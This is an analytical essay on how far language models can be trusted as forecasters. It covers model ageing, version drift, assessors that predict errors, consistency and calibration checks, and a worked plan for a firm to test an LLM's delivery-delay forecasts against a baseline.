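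Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington suggested that the pattern was a slight smile, which the non-criminals seemed to have. The two sets of photographs came from different sources, and a held-out test wouldn't have revealed the problem because its photographs came from those same sources. The 95% may have been an accurate measurement for that collection but no guide to whether the next person would be classified correctly.

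Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, bases trust on indicators outside the program's inner workings. Some are technical, such as error rates and robustness checks. Others concern scientific practice, including whether the developers built accepted concepts and theories into the program. The rest are social and include replication, debate and acceptance by the relevant communities. He says all of these come in degrees and no single one guarantees reliability.

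By these criteria, the best LLM forecasters have decent technical indicators and, thanks to public tournaments, some social ones. They are weakest on scientific practice. Physics explains why the present state of the atmosphere should determine tomorrow's weather, but nobody has a comparable theory of why training on text should be enough to forecast elections. Engineers trusted queueing models before they could explain them, so the lack of a theory doesn't rule out trusting LLMs. But it does leave fewer reasons to expect LLMs to succeed on new kinds of question. Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

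The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that a high success rate doesn't make an algorithm reliable if its rare errors are bad enough. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its navigation software had a flawless record on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the 16 bits the software had set aside to store it.

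Durán replies that if a serious error looks random, the user should run the program again under the same conditions, and may put the error down to bad luck if it doesn't recur. If conditions have changed, as when people started wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, he says she should suspend her trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If a better indicator of reliability undermines the old one, she must switch to it. For errors that no indicator covers, he relies on people to challenge the output. In one case, a program flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A doctor could have discovered this by checking her history.

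The reply about random errors works badly for LLMs, because much of their behaviour is random by design. If a model misreads the news in one run out of fifty, a correct second run doesn't justify dismissing the error as bad luck, since it will recur about once every fifty runs. The advice to suspend trust when circumstances change is sound, but someone has to notice the change. Durán concedes that his conditions probably don't cover every case, and that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

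Rare errors can outweigh a good average if they are expensive enough. If each good forecast saves a firm $500, and one in a thousand causes a loss of $1 million, the firm loses about $500 per forecast on average, even though 99.9% of the forecasts are good. If a model makes no serious errors on 300 independent questions, the tester can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 1%.

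### How models age

An LLM's weights stay fixed as the world changes, so its error rate may rise after the test. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tried to measure this with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that uses an LLM to write new questions each day about what news articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR reported. The study used 31,510 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. Over those five years, the models' performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones.

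These figures probably overstate the loss of forecasting skill. The early questions concern events from before the models' training cutoffs, so part of the fall occurs because the answers to later questions weren't in the training data. The questions also come from news reports written after the event and have the faults Paleka and colleagues described. One sample question is how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out years earlier.

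Performance also declined even when the models could read recent news articles, though the articles did improve their answers. Dai and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep updating their models. The archive the models could search was limited, and today's best scaffolds search much more thoroughly, so the size of the effect may now be different. Still, an error rate measured in the month of a model's release may not hold a year later.

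### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. The article includes no scores, and the Institute was still preparing a better test.

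Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a tester can score only about one question in five, and she never sees what would have happened if the condition had turned out differently.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. If it is bad, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the next year has a 70% chance of being bad too. If it is good, these figures are 40% and 20%. In this example, the winner has no effect on the economy. Yet the chance of a bad year is 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, because a bad economy makes both a Democratic win and another bad year more likely.

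A forecaster can remove this distortion by making a separate forecast for each state of the economy and of any other factor that affects both the election and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Astral Codex Ten says that at least one company does something similar but that nobody has studied how well it works. The Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the result. The researchers will then have to assume that a forecaster's relative skill at the different kinds of question carries over from the game to the real world.

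No comparable test of long-range AI forecasts exists. We know of one study of 25-year forecasts, and its forecasters were human. An LLM's 25-year forecasts recorded in 2026 can't be scored until 2051, when probably nobody will still be using that model. Training a model only on old text might allow a faster test, but so far only for small models.

Forecasts about AI itself have gone wrong even over short periods. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in a 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

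A long list of successful forecasts on related questions can be weak evidence of skill. If 50 questions about AI all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average score is about as informative as the score on two independent questions. A long list of misses may likewise amount to only one or two mistakes. Some experts reasonably see no special problem in such misses, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty and AI's capabilities tend to rise together.

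Others think the usual forecasting method fails on questions about AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but people who extrapolated boldly from the growth of computing power did better on these questions. The Institute's staff say that telling an AI forecaster to adopt the bolder view doesn't fix this, because it raises all its estimates without working out the implications. The human forecasters made the same mistake, so a test that compares AI only with them wouldn't reveal it.

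### Whether prediction from data looks backward

Felin and Sako explain failures of this kind more generally, arguing that an AI's predictions are "always backward-looking" because they depend on past data, and that AI has no mechanism for going well beyond its training. They recommend AI for well-defined, recurring problems with plenty of data, and human judgment for open-ended ones where data are scarce or contested.

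Much of their evidence is out of date. They cite LLMs that couldn't work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister (the answer is two), or continue a letter sequence in a rearranged alphabet. They also cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of unpublished visual puzzles on which people still beat every program at the end of 2024. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. On the third version, which people can solve completely, the foundation's like-for-like score for the best model rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. People still do better on new puzzles, but the gap has shrunk too fast to support a claim about what AI can't do in principle.

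Every forecaster relies on past data, whether through a meteorologist's equations, a superforecaster's experience or an LLM's training. LLM systems can also read current news before they answer, and the best of them have predicted events that happened after their training about as well as skilled people. That would be very hard to explain if they could only repeat old associations.

Felin and Sako's argument is stronger for decisions that create new facts. When the founders of Airbnb proposed letting strangers stay in people's homes, investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea. The founders built a rating system to create the missing trust, and so produced evidence that hadn't existed before. Felin and Sako also cite research showing that venture capitalists who rely on data favour startups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to achieve major success.

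But if 1% of such startups succeed, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance lacks only resolution, the ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures, and testers can measure that. The Airbnb example mainly shows the value of trying things out. It doesn't show that people forecast such cases better than machines, because most of the human experts who looked at Airbnb didn't see its promise either.

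### When the tested system changes

A record also applies only to the version tested, and LLM systems change often, sometimes under the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether they could tell if numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while the older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period. Providers now usually let customers choose a specific version, but they eventually retire old ones.

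Wording can matter as much. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one small LLM's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Leading models are probably much less sensitive than that. In a more relevant 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on forecasting questions. Most made very little difference, though asking the models to reason in a Bayesian way made the forecasts noticeably worse. Some prompts still matter a lot, such as the descriptions of an imaginary economist that shifted the inflation forecasts.

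An LLM can answer the same question differently between runs even when the tester tries to prevent it. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open LLM 1,000 times, with settings chosen to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping slightly changes the order of the arithmetic.

For probability forecasts, the cost of this variation is easy to calculate. If a model's forecasts for one question vary from run to run, the expected Brier penalty of a single run is

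(average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

A standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the score, about as much as Cassi gained by checking its forecasts against the market price. Averaging five independent runs cuts this to 0.002, so a tester who averages five runs and a user who asks once are using systems with different error rates.

The decline of Metaculus's own bots relative to better-equipped rivals suggests that the scaffold matters too. A published score therefore applies to a particular combination of model version, prompt, scaffold and number of runs. If a bot's developer replaces the model halfway through a season, the season's score reflects the developer's choices as much as it reflects either model. That may be useful to someone buying a forecasting service, since she will also get the developer's future choices, but it is weaker evidence about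 the version she will use next.

### Predicting where a model will succeed

Denning's complaint that nobody has found a safe operating range for LLMs is partly out of date, because researchers have defined such a range and started to map it. Zhou and colleagues call it the valid operating range, the set of cases for which someone can reliably predict that the system will be correct and safe. Formally, the system's average success within the range must reach a chosen level, and predictions of its success must be accurate enough, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

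They illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. If one car fails only on winding roads, its passengers can check the route and stay at home if it is winding. If another fails for no discernible reason, the same average is much less useful. Predictability is different from success, since a program that is always wrong is perfectly predictable.

To find the range, researchers train a second model, called an assessor, to predict whether the first will get a given question right. Zhou and colleagues introduced one such method, ADeLe, in 2025. They had an LLM rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, usually from 0 to 5, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires. They also recorded which questions each of 15 LLMs answered correctly, then trained the assessor, a random forest, on the ratings and results.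 For a new question, the assessor needs only the ratings, so it can predict the result before the LLM being tested has answered.

The ADeLe assessor had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.81 on tasks left out of its training. On the left-out tasks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average. An assessor made by retraining an LLM did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new ones. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the ADeLe assessor's AUC on new tasks was also 0.81, and its predicted probabilities were off by about 3 points on average.

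This is good evidence that success on unfamiliar questions is partly predictable. Still, an AUC of 0.81 means that, given one question the LLM got right and one it got wrong, the assessor ranks the wrong one higher about one time in five. That is far less precise than the clock speed limit a chip maker can specify. The 15 models are also old. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both papers, has research funding from OpenAI.

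An imperfect assessor can still be useful if people leave some questions unanswered. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3 models reformatted messy data, and researchers rejected every case that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct results rose from 55% of all cases to 69% of those that remained. The PredictaBoard benchmark extends the idea by reporting how many questions a user would have to reject to stay within a given error rate. Its developers call the remaining questions the "safe operating zone".

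A good enough assessor could in principle foresee nearly every mistake on ADeLe's questions, because they have settled answers, but even the best assessor couldn't do this for forecasts of uncertain events. If an event really has a 70% chance, nobody can know in advance whether a 70% forecast will turn out to be on the right side, and an assessor that tried to predict this would be right at most 70% of the time. An operating range for forecasts would instead have to consist of question types on which the model's probabilities are well calibrated and beat a stated baseline. Mapping that range would require enough resolved questions of each type, and relying on it would mean assuming, as with any other test, that the next question resembles the ones already used.

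## How a user could test a language model as a predictor

Denning tells users to verify LLMs independently before making decisions, but he doesn't say how. A user could check the forecast itself, the facts and reasoning given with it, or the system's earlier forecasts on the same kind of question. Only a record of earlier forecasts can show how large the errors usually are, and building one takes planning.

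Suppose a pump manufacturer has about 20 orders for parts due each week. One in five arrives late, which the firm defines as more than five working days after the agreed date. The purchasing manager wants an LLM to estimate, four weeks before each order is due, the chance that it will be late.

### The forecast and its explanation

If the LLM gives an order a 35% chance of being late, the manager can't check that number before the delivery date, and a single delivery won't show whether it was right. She can ask a colleague or another LLM for a second opinion, but two forecasters can agree and both be wrong. She can confirm little more in advance than that the order hasn't already arrived.

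She can check the explanation immediately. Perhaps the LLM wrote that the supplier delivered four of its last ten orders late and that dockworkers plan to strike. She can check the first claim against her own records and the second on a news site. If only one of the ten orders was late, she should correct the figure and ask again. Metaculus's bot makers often report that a bot mistakes an open question for a resolved one, and this kind of check catches that error too.

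A forecast can be wrong even when the facts in its explanation are true. The same record and the same strike could support 25% or 50%, and she can't tell from the explanation which is closer. The explanation also may not describe how the LLM reached its number. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide for language researchers, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn that an LLM asked how it arrived at an answer may give a textbook account of what it should have considered, whether or not it did.

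If her staff always correct the facts before using a forecast, she needs to test the LLM and the staff together. The LLM's record on its own could be much worse.

### Setting up the test

Before collecting forecasts, the manager has to decide which errors matter. Suppose a backup part from a local dealer costs $400, and a late order costs $2,000 in lost production if she has no backup. Buying the backup is worthwhile when the chance of a late delivery is above 400/2,000, or 20%. A forecast of 90% when the true chance is 70% costs her nothing, because she would buy the backup either way. But a forecast of 10% when the true chance is 30% would lead her to skip a backup worth buying, which costs her money on average.

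A small improvement in the Brier score can be worth a lot here. If she knows only that 20% of orders are late, she expects to lose $400 per order whether she always buys a backup or never does. Now suppose a forecaster correctly gives half the orders a 6% chance and the other half 34%. She buys backups only for the riskier half, and her average cost falls to

0.5 × 0.06 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $400 = $260

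The Brier score improves from 0.16 to about 0.14. She decides that an improvement of 0.02 over her existing method would justify changing it.

That method is her baseline, and it should be a good one. The firm can easily calculate how often each supplier was late over the past year. An LLM that beats a 20% forecast for every order, but not these supplier averages, is no better than a spreadsheet. With about 1,000 orders a year on file, the firm could also follow Denning's advice and train a small feedforward network on the supplier, the part and the season.

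The manager then fixes the model version, the prompt, the search tools and the number of runs, since a change in any of them can change the error rate. Conde and colleagues advise researchers to send questions through a programming interface rather than a chat window. A chat service may add hidden instructions and usually doesn't let users adjust the settings, and earlier questions in a conversation can influence later answers. If researchers send questions as a list, Conde and colleagues suggest sending the list twice, in different orders. If the two sets of answers correlate below 0.96, the answers are probably influencing one another.

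The provider of a closed model may change how the model behaves, so the user should ask for a dated version, or download an open-weight model and keep a copy. The news and the search engine can still change under either option. Tools for tracking versions of prompts and data are still immature, according to *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025). A dated folder containing the prompt, the settings and the program is enough for a single firm.

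She can choose the prompt by trying several on last year's orders. The delivery records are private, so the LLM is unlikely to have trained on them, which is one of the safeguards Ludwig and colleagues recommended for backtests. But its training data may cover last year's port strike, or its search tool may find later reports of it. She should therefore use the backtest to choose a prompt and new orders to measure the error.

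### Recording and scoring

Four weeks before each delivery date, a program asks for the LLM's forecast, calculates the baseline's, and stores both with a timestamp. The program has to include every order. If the LLM fails to return a usable number, the program should follow a rule the manager chose beforehand, such as entering the baseline's forecast. Otherwise the final score will leave out some of the system's worst failures.

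The buyers shouldn't see the forecasts during the test. A buyer who sees a 60% chance of a late delivery might phone the supplier every day and so get the part on time, which would make a good forecast look bad.

Once the outcomes are known, the manager calculates each forecast's Brier penalty and, for each order, subtracts the LLM's penalty from the baseline's. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works better than comparing two separate intervals. Most of the variation in Brier penalties comes from some questions being harder than others, so two systems' intervals can look alike even if one system did better on every question. Subtracting the penalties removes much of that variation.

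She uses the first ten weeks, or 200 orders, to recalibrate the LLM and later orders to measure its error. Splitting the orders by date is safer than splitting at random, because orders from the same week share the same strikes and storms. She also shouldn't reuse someone else's correction. Yuan and colleagues took a fixed recalibration from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which Alur had helped build, and applied it to forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which made the Brier score 1.7% worse. That correction turns a 20% forecast into about 8%, so the pump firm wouldn't buy backups it needs.

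### How many orders the test needs

The number of orders depends on the size of the gap she wants to detect and on how much the differences in penalty vary from order to order. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the true gap if it is as large as she supposes. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.15, she needs about 440 orders to detect a gap of 0.02.

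| Standard deviation of the differences | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 785 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.15 | 1,766 | 442 | 110 |
| 0.20 | 3,140 | 785 | 196 |

The results in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* imply a standard deviation of about 0.12, if the spread was the same for both question types. But Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's forecasts with a revised version of them. An LLM and a table of supplier averages will probably disagree more, which would increase the spread. The manager can estimate the spread from her backtest before she commits to a schedule.

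At 20 orders a week, 440 orders take 22 weeks. This assumes that the orders are independent, but a storm can delay every order due that week. If the differences for any two orders from the same week have a correlation of 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

She would then need about 860 orders, or 43 weeks. Adding ten weeks for recalibration and five to wait for the last outcomes brings the whole test to 58 weeks. A two-month strike would make the outcomes in different weeks correlated, so the test would take even longer.

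Suppose that after 860 orders the LLM's Brier score is 0.119 and the baseline's is 0.140. The gap is 0.021, and under the same assumptions its 95% interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.035. The LLM is almost certainly better than the baseline, but it may not be 0.02 better. She should have decided before the test whether to adopt any system that beats the baseline or only one that clearly beats it by 0.02. Showing a clear 0.02 advantage would take many more orders. To calculate the interval, she can repeatedly draw whole weeks at random and recompute the gap. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) resampled whole dates in the same way in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, which tested 15 LLMs on the daily returns of company shares.

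Their results show that a modest test may reveal little about accuracy. They asked about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of a company and a date, spread over 50 dates. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and one model was clearly more accurate than the other in just 32 of the 105 possible pairs of models. If the manager tests five LLMs and picks the one with the best score, some of its lead will be luck, so she should test it again on new orders.

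She should also look separately at orders with forecasts near 20%, where her decision changes. Even with 200 such orders, the margin of error on the share that arrive late is about 5.5 percentage points, before allowing for correlation between orders.

### After the test

The manager has to keep scoring the forecasts after her staff start using them. Buying a backup from a dealer doesn't change whether the original order arrives late, so she can still score those orders. If buyers also use the forecasts to decide which suppliers to chase, she needs to exempt some randomly chosen orders from the extra chasing and score those.

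Monthly scores will show a sudden collapse but not a slow decline. In a month of about 87 orders, the gap between the LLM's score and the baseline's has a standard error of a little over 0.02, as large as the improvement she was hoping for. She could take most of a year to notice that the LLM's advantage has disappeared.

When the provider releases a new version, she can run it alongside the old one on the same orders. Two similar versions will probably give similar forecasts, so the differences in penalty vary less. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 200 independent orders are enough to detect a gap of 0.01. This works only while the provider still offers the old version, which it may withdraw before a 58-week test ends.

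The procedure is impractical for slower outcomes. To learn how well an LLM predicts which suppliers will go bankrupt within three years, she would have to wait three years for a full set of results, and by then the model might no longer be sold. She could test it on missed payments within three months instead, but she would have to assume that skill at predicting missed payments carries over to predicting bankruptcy.

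### Rare and expensive failures

An average score is a poor measure of how well an LLM predicts rare disasters. Suppose a factory stops if one part arrives a month late. The manager counts it as a failure when the LLM gives a late delivery less than a 5% chance and the part then arrives a month late, because her staff wouldn't have bought a backup. This definition counts bad luck as well as bad forecasting, but the firm loses the same money either way.

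If failures have probability p and are independent, the chance of seeing none in n forecasts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After n forecasts without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Yuan and colleagues used this calculation when they checked 50 sets of related questions that an LLM had approved. They found no mistakes, but the error rate could have been as high as 5.8%. Pooling three such checks, for a total of 150 sets, lowered this upper limit to 2%.

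The manager would need about 3,000 forecasts without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. At 20 forecasts a week, that would take almost three years, even if every order were for the critical part. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4,700.

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long ago, with much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

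Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli took test data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. People who build forecasting bots also rewrite their prompts after a badly wrong forecast, and a rewritten prompt may cause new errors as well as fix old ones.

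Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. Suppose a program handles one input a day in service and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second. If the program just meets the 10-billion-hour requirement, it would fail on average once every 1.3 years of testing. An LLM forecaster also gets only a few questions a day from the firm and could answer thousands, but testers can't check its answers that quickly because they have to wait for each delivery to find out whether the forecast was right. Testing on past orders would be faster but risks leakage.

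Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, to test results raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough for the most critical uses. Even a perfect test record gives limited assurance: if someone starts out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely and then sees 3,000 forecasts without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures is only about one half.

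Most business decisions can tolerate a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. But where a single failure would be ruinous, a user has to limit the damage in some other way. For example, the pump firm can keep a spare of the critical part in stock whatever the LLM forecasts.

### Consistency checks

A user who can't wait for outcomes can look for forecasts that contradict each other. If the LLM gives an order a 45% chance of arriving late and, when asked separately, a 70% chance of arriving on time, the two add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong. Someone could bet against both at those odds and profit whatever happened, using a set of bets that philosophers and economists call a Dutch book.

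Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked on such bets. For each share, they divided the next day's possible return into four ranges, then asked each model for the probabilities of the ranges and their combinations in separate conversations. In one case, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar for that model and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst of the 15 models.

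Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent. Telling it that the user had drunk coffee that morning increased the guaranteed profit, and telling it that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" increased it far more. The manager can run a similar test by adding an irrelevant sentence to her prompt and checking whether the forecasts change.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results. Most of its models did very well on two simple checks, one of which was whether they gave bitcoin at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. The models may have done better because they considered an event's possible outcomes together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. The manager's program will normally ask about one order at a time, so Andrews and Sarkar's test with separate questions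 is closer to her case.

A contradiction between forecasts shows that at least one is wrong, but forecasts can also be consistent and still all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who never contradicts himself but is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Across their 15 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but better models may simply be better at both.

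The relationship between consistency and accuracy also depends on which contradiction the tester looks for. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten checks tried on LLMs from 2024. One tested whether the chance of an event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equalled the chance of both. Failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The simplest check was whether the chances of yes and no add up to 100%, which a forecaster can pass by always answering 50%. For failures on this check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

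Forcing forecasts to be consistent with each other doesn't help much either. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from adjusting an LLM's answers to make them more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues made the smallest changes that would remove every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. Training a second LLM to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revise them improved the score by 9.3%. But the gain was about the same when they dropped the penalty for inconsistency from that training, so greater consistency doesn't seem to have caused it.

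Consistency checks are most useful for questions that take a long time to resolve, because they don't require known outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on events due by 2028, and a tester can run them today. If an LLM fails many of them, a user has good reason to distrust its long-range forecasts, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are reliable.

### Agreement between runs

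The manager could also ask the LLM about each order five times to measure how much the forecast varies by chance between runs. A narrow spread doesn't show that the forecast is reliable, because all the runs may share the same errors. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions, and the answers still contradicted one another.

Averaging runs is more useful than measuring their spread. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6%, which wasn't clearly worse than the 9.3% improvement from their more elaborate method. Asking several LLMs may remove some errors that one model repeats, but the models were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

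### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a record of past errors to calculate a range for the next case. Suppose the firm asks the LLM how many days early or late each order will arrive. It ranks the sizes of the LLM's errors on 99 past orders from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If this is six days, the range for the next order runs from six days before the forecast delivery date to six days after it. This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual delivery date.

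The guarantee holds for any model, even a very bad one, but a very bad model will produce wide ranges. It assumes that the 99 past orders and the new one are exchangeable. A new port strike breaks this assumption, and so does applying the old errors to a new version of the LLM.

The 90% is also an average over all orders. If nine orders in ten are routine and the range covers 95% of them, it can cover as few as 45% of the unusual ones and still reach 90% overall. The firm can calculate a separate range for unusual orders, but it then has fewer past errors to base it on. The method is less helpful for a yes-or-no question, because the only possible answers are "late", "on time" and "either", and "either" doesn't help the manager decide what to do.

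### Published benchmarks

Public tests such as ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments can help the manager decide which systems to try. They are free and include far more forecasts than she could collect in a few months. A system that does badly on them even with good search tools is probably not worth a year of testing.

But those tests mostly concern elections, wars, share prices and economic statistics, and their scores apply to particular scaffolds. An LLM that forecasts elections well may be no help in making predictions about a small maker of pump seals that never appears in the news. The supplier averages may already capture most of what anyone can predict about such a firm, and she can find out whether the LLM adds anything to them only by testing it on her own orders.

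## Whether people and organisations can do that checking

The pump manager's test would take 58 weeks, and few people who ask an LLM for a forecast will do anything like it. Most will read the answer and decide whether it seems trustworthy. Experiments suggest that people who judge LLMs this way trust them too much. Organisations have more staff and better records, but the official guidance and laws they follow contain little about measuring an LLM's errors.

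### Judging an answer by reading it

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

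The team then reworded the explanations to match the probability the model assigned internally to its answer, so that a doubtful answer might begin with "I am not sure". People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps with questions of fact, but a forecast usually comes with a stated probability already, and users can't learn from better wording whether such probabilities are well calibrated.

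Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can therefore use some clues to spot errors, but a wrong forecast may come with real sources and a consistent explanation.

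People also judge an LLM by its earlier answers. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people doing this across 79 tasks. Participants learned whether an LLM had answered one question correctly, then judged how likely it was to answer another correctly. They generalised in consistent ways, but the models' actual performance often didn't match their judgements. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers had led people to trust them on too many kinds of question.

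Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes. Still, a few good forecasts are weak evidence of any model's skill. Suppose half of all forecasting systems predict 70% of events correctly and the other half predict only 50% correctly. If a system makes three correct predictions in a row, the chance that it is one of the better ones rises from 50% to only 73%.

### People with an LLM assistant

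In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether an LLM helps people forecast. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to predict six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

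The average error was 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the biased one. The similar gains are odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, explains much of this. Many participants gave numbers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with bitcoin's price. The biased assistant tended to push them towards higher numbers, which happened to help. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave it out only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than the original ones.

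The study shows that a strong assistant that discusses forecasts is better than a weak one that doesn't. It had no group that worked without an LLM, so it can't show how much either assistant improves on working alone. The two strong assistants differed from the control both in ability and in how readily they gave numbers, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

With the bitcoin question left out, individuals who had the biased assistant did better than the control group, but their group's median forecast did worse, with an error of 0.28 on the study's standardised scale compared with 0.15 for the control group. This matters to any organisation that combines its employees' forecasts. The assistant probably prevented some wild guesses while pulling everyone in the same wrong direction. Taking a median already removes the effect of wild guesses, but it can't remove an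 error that most of the group shares.

### People against an LLM

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft study led from the University of Michigan, compared people with LLMs directly. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Each LLM read summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a ranking. The researchers published the predictions before the fundraising ended, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced them.

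The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 to the final ranking, where guessing would give 0 and a perfect match would give 1. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45. A ranking built from the choices of 346 managers, who each compared three pairs, scored 0.19.

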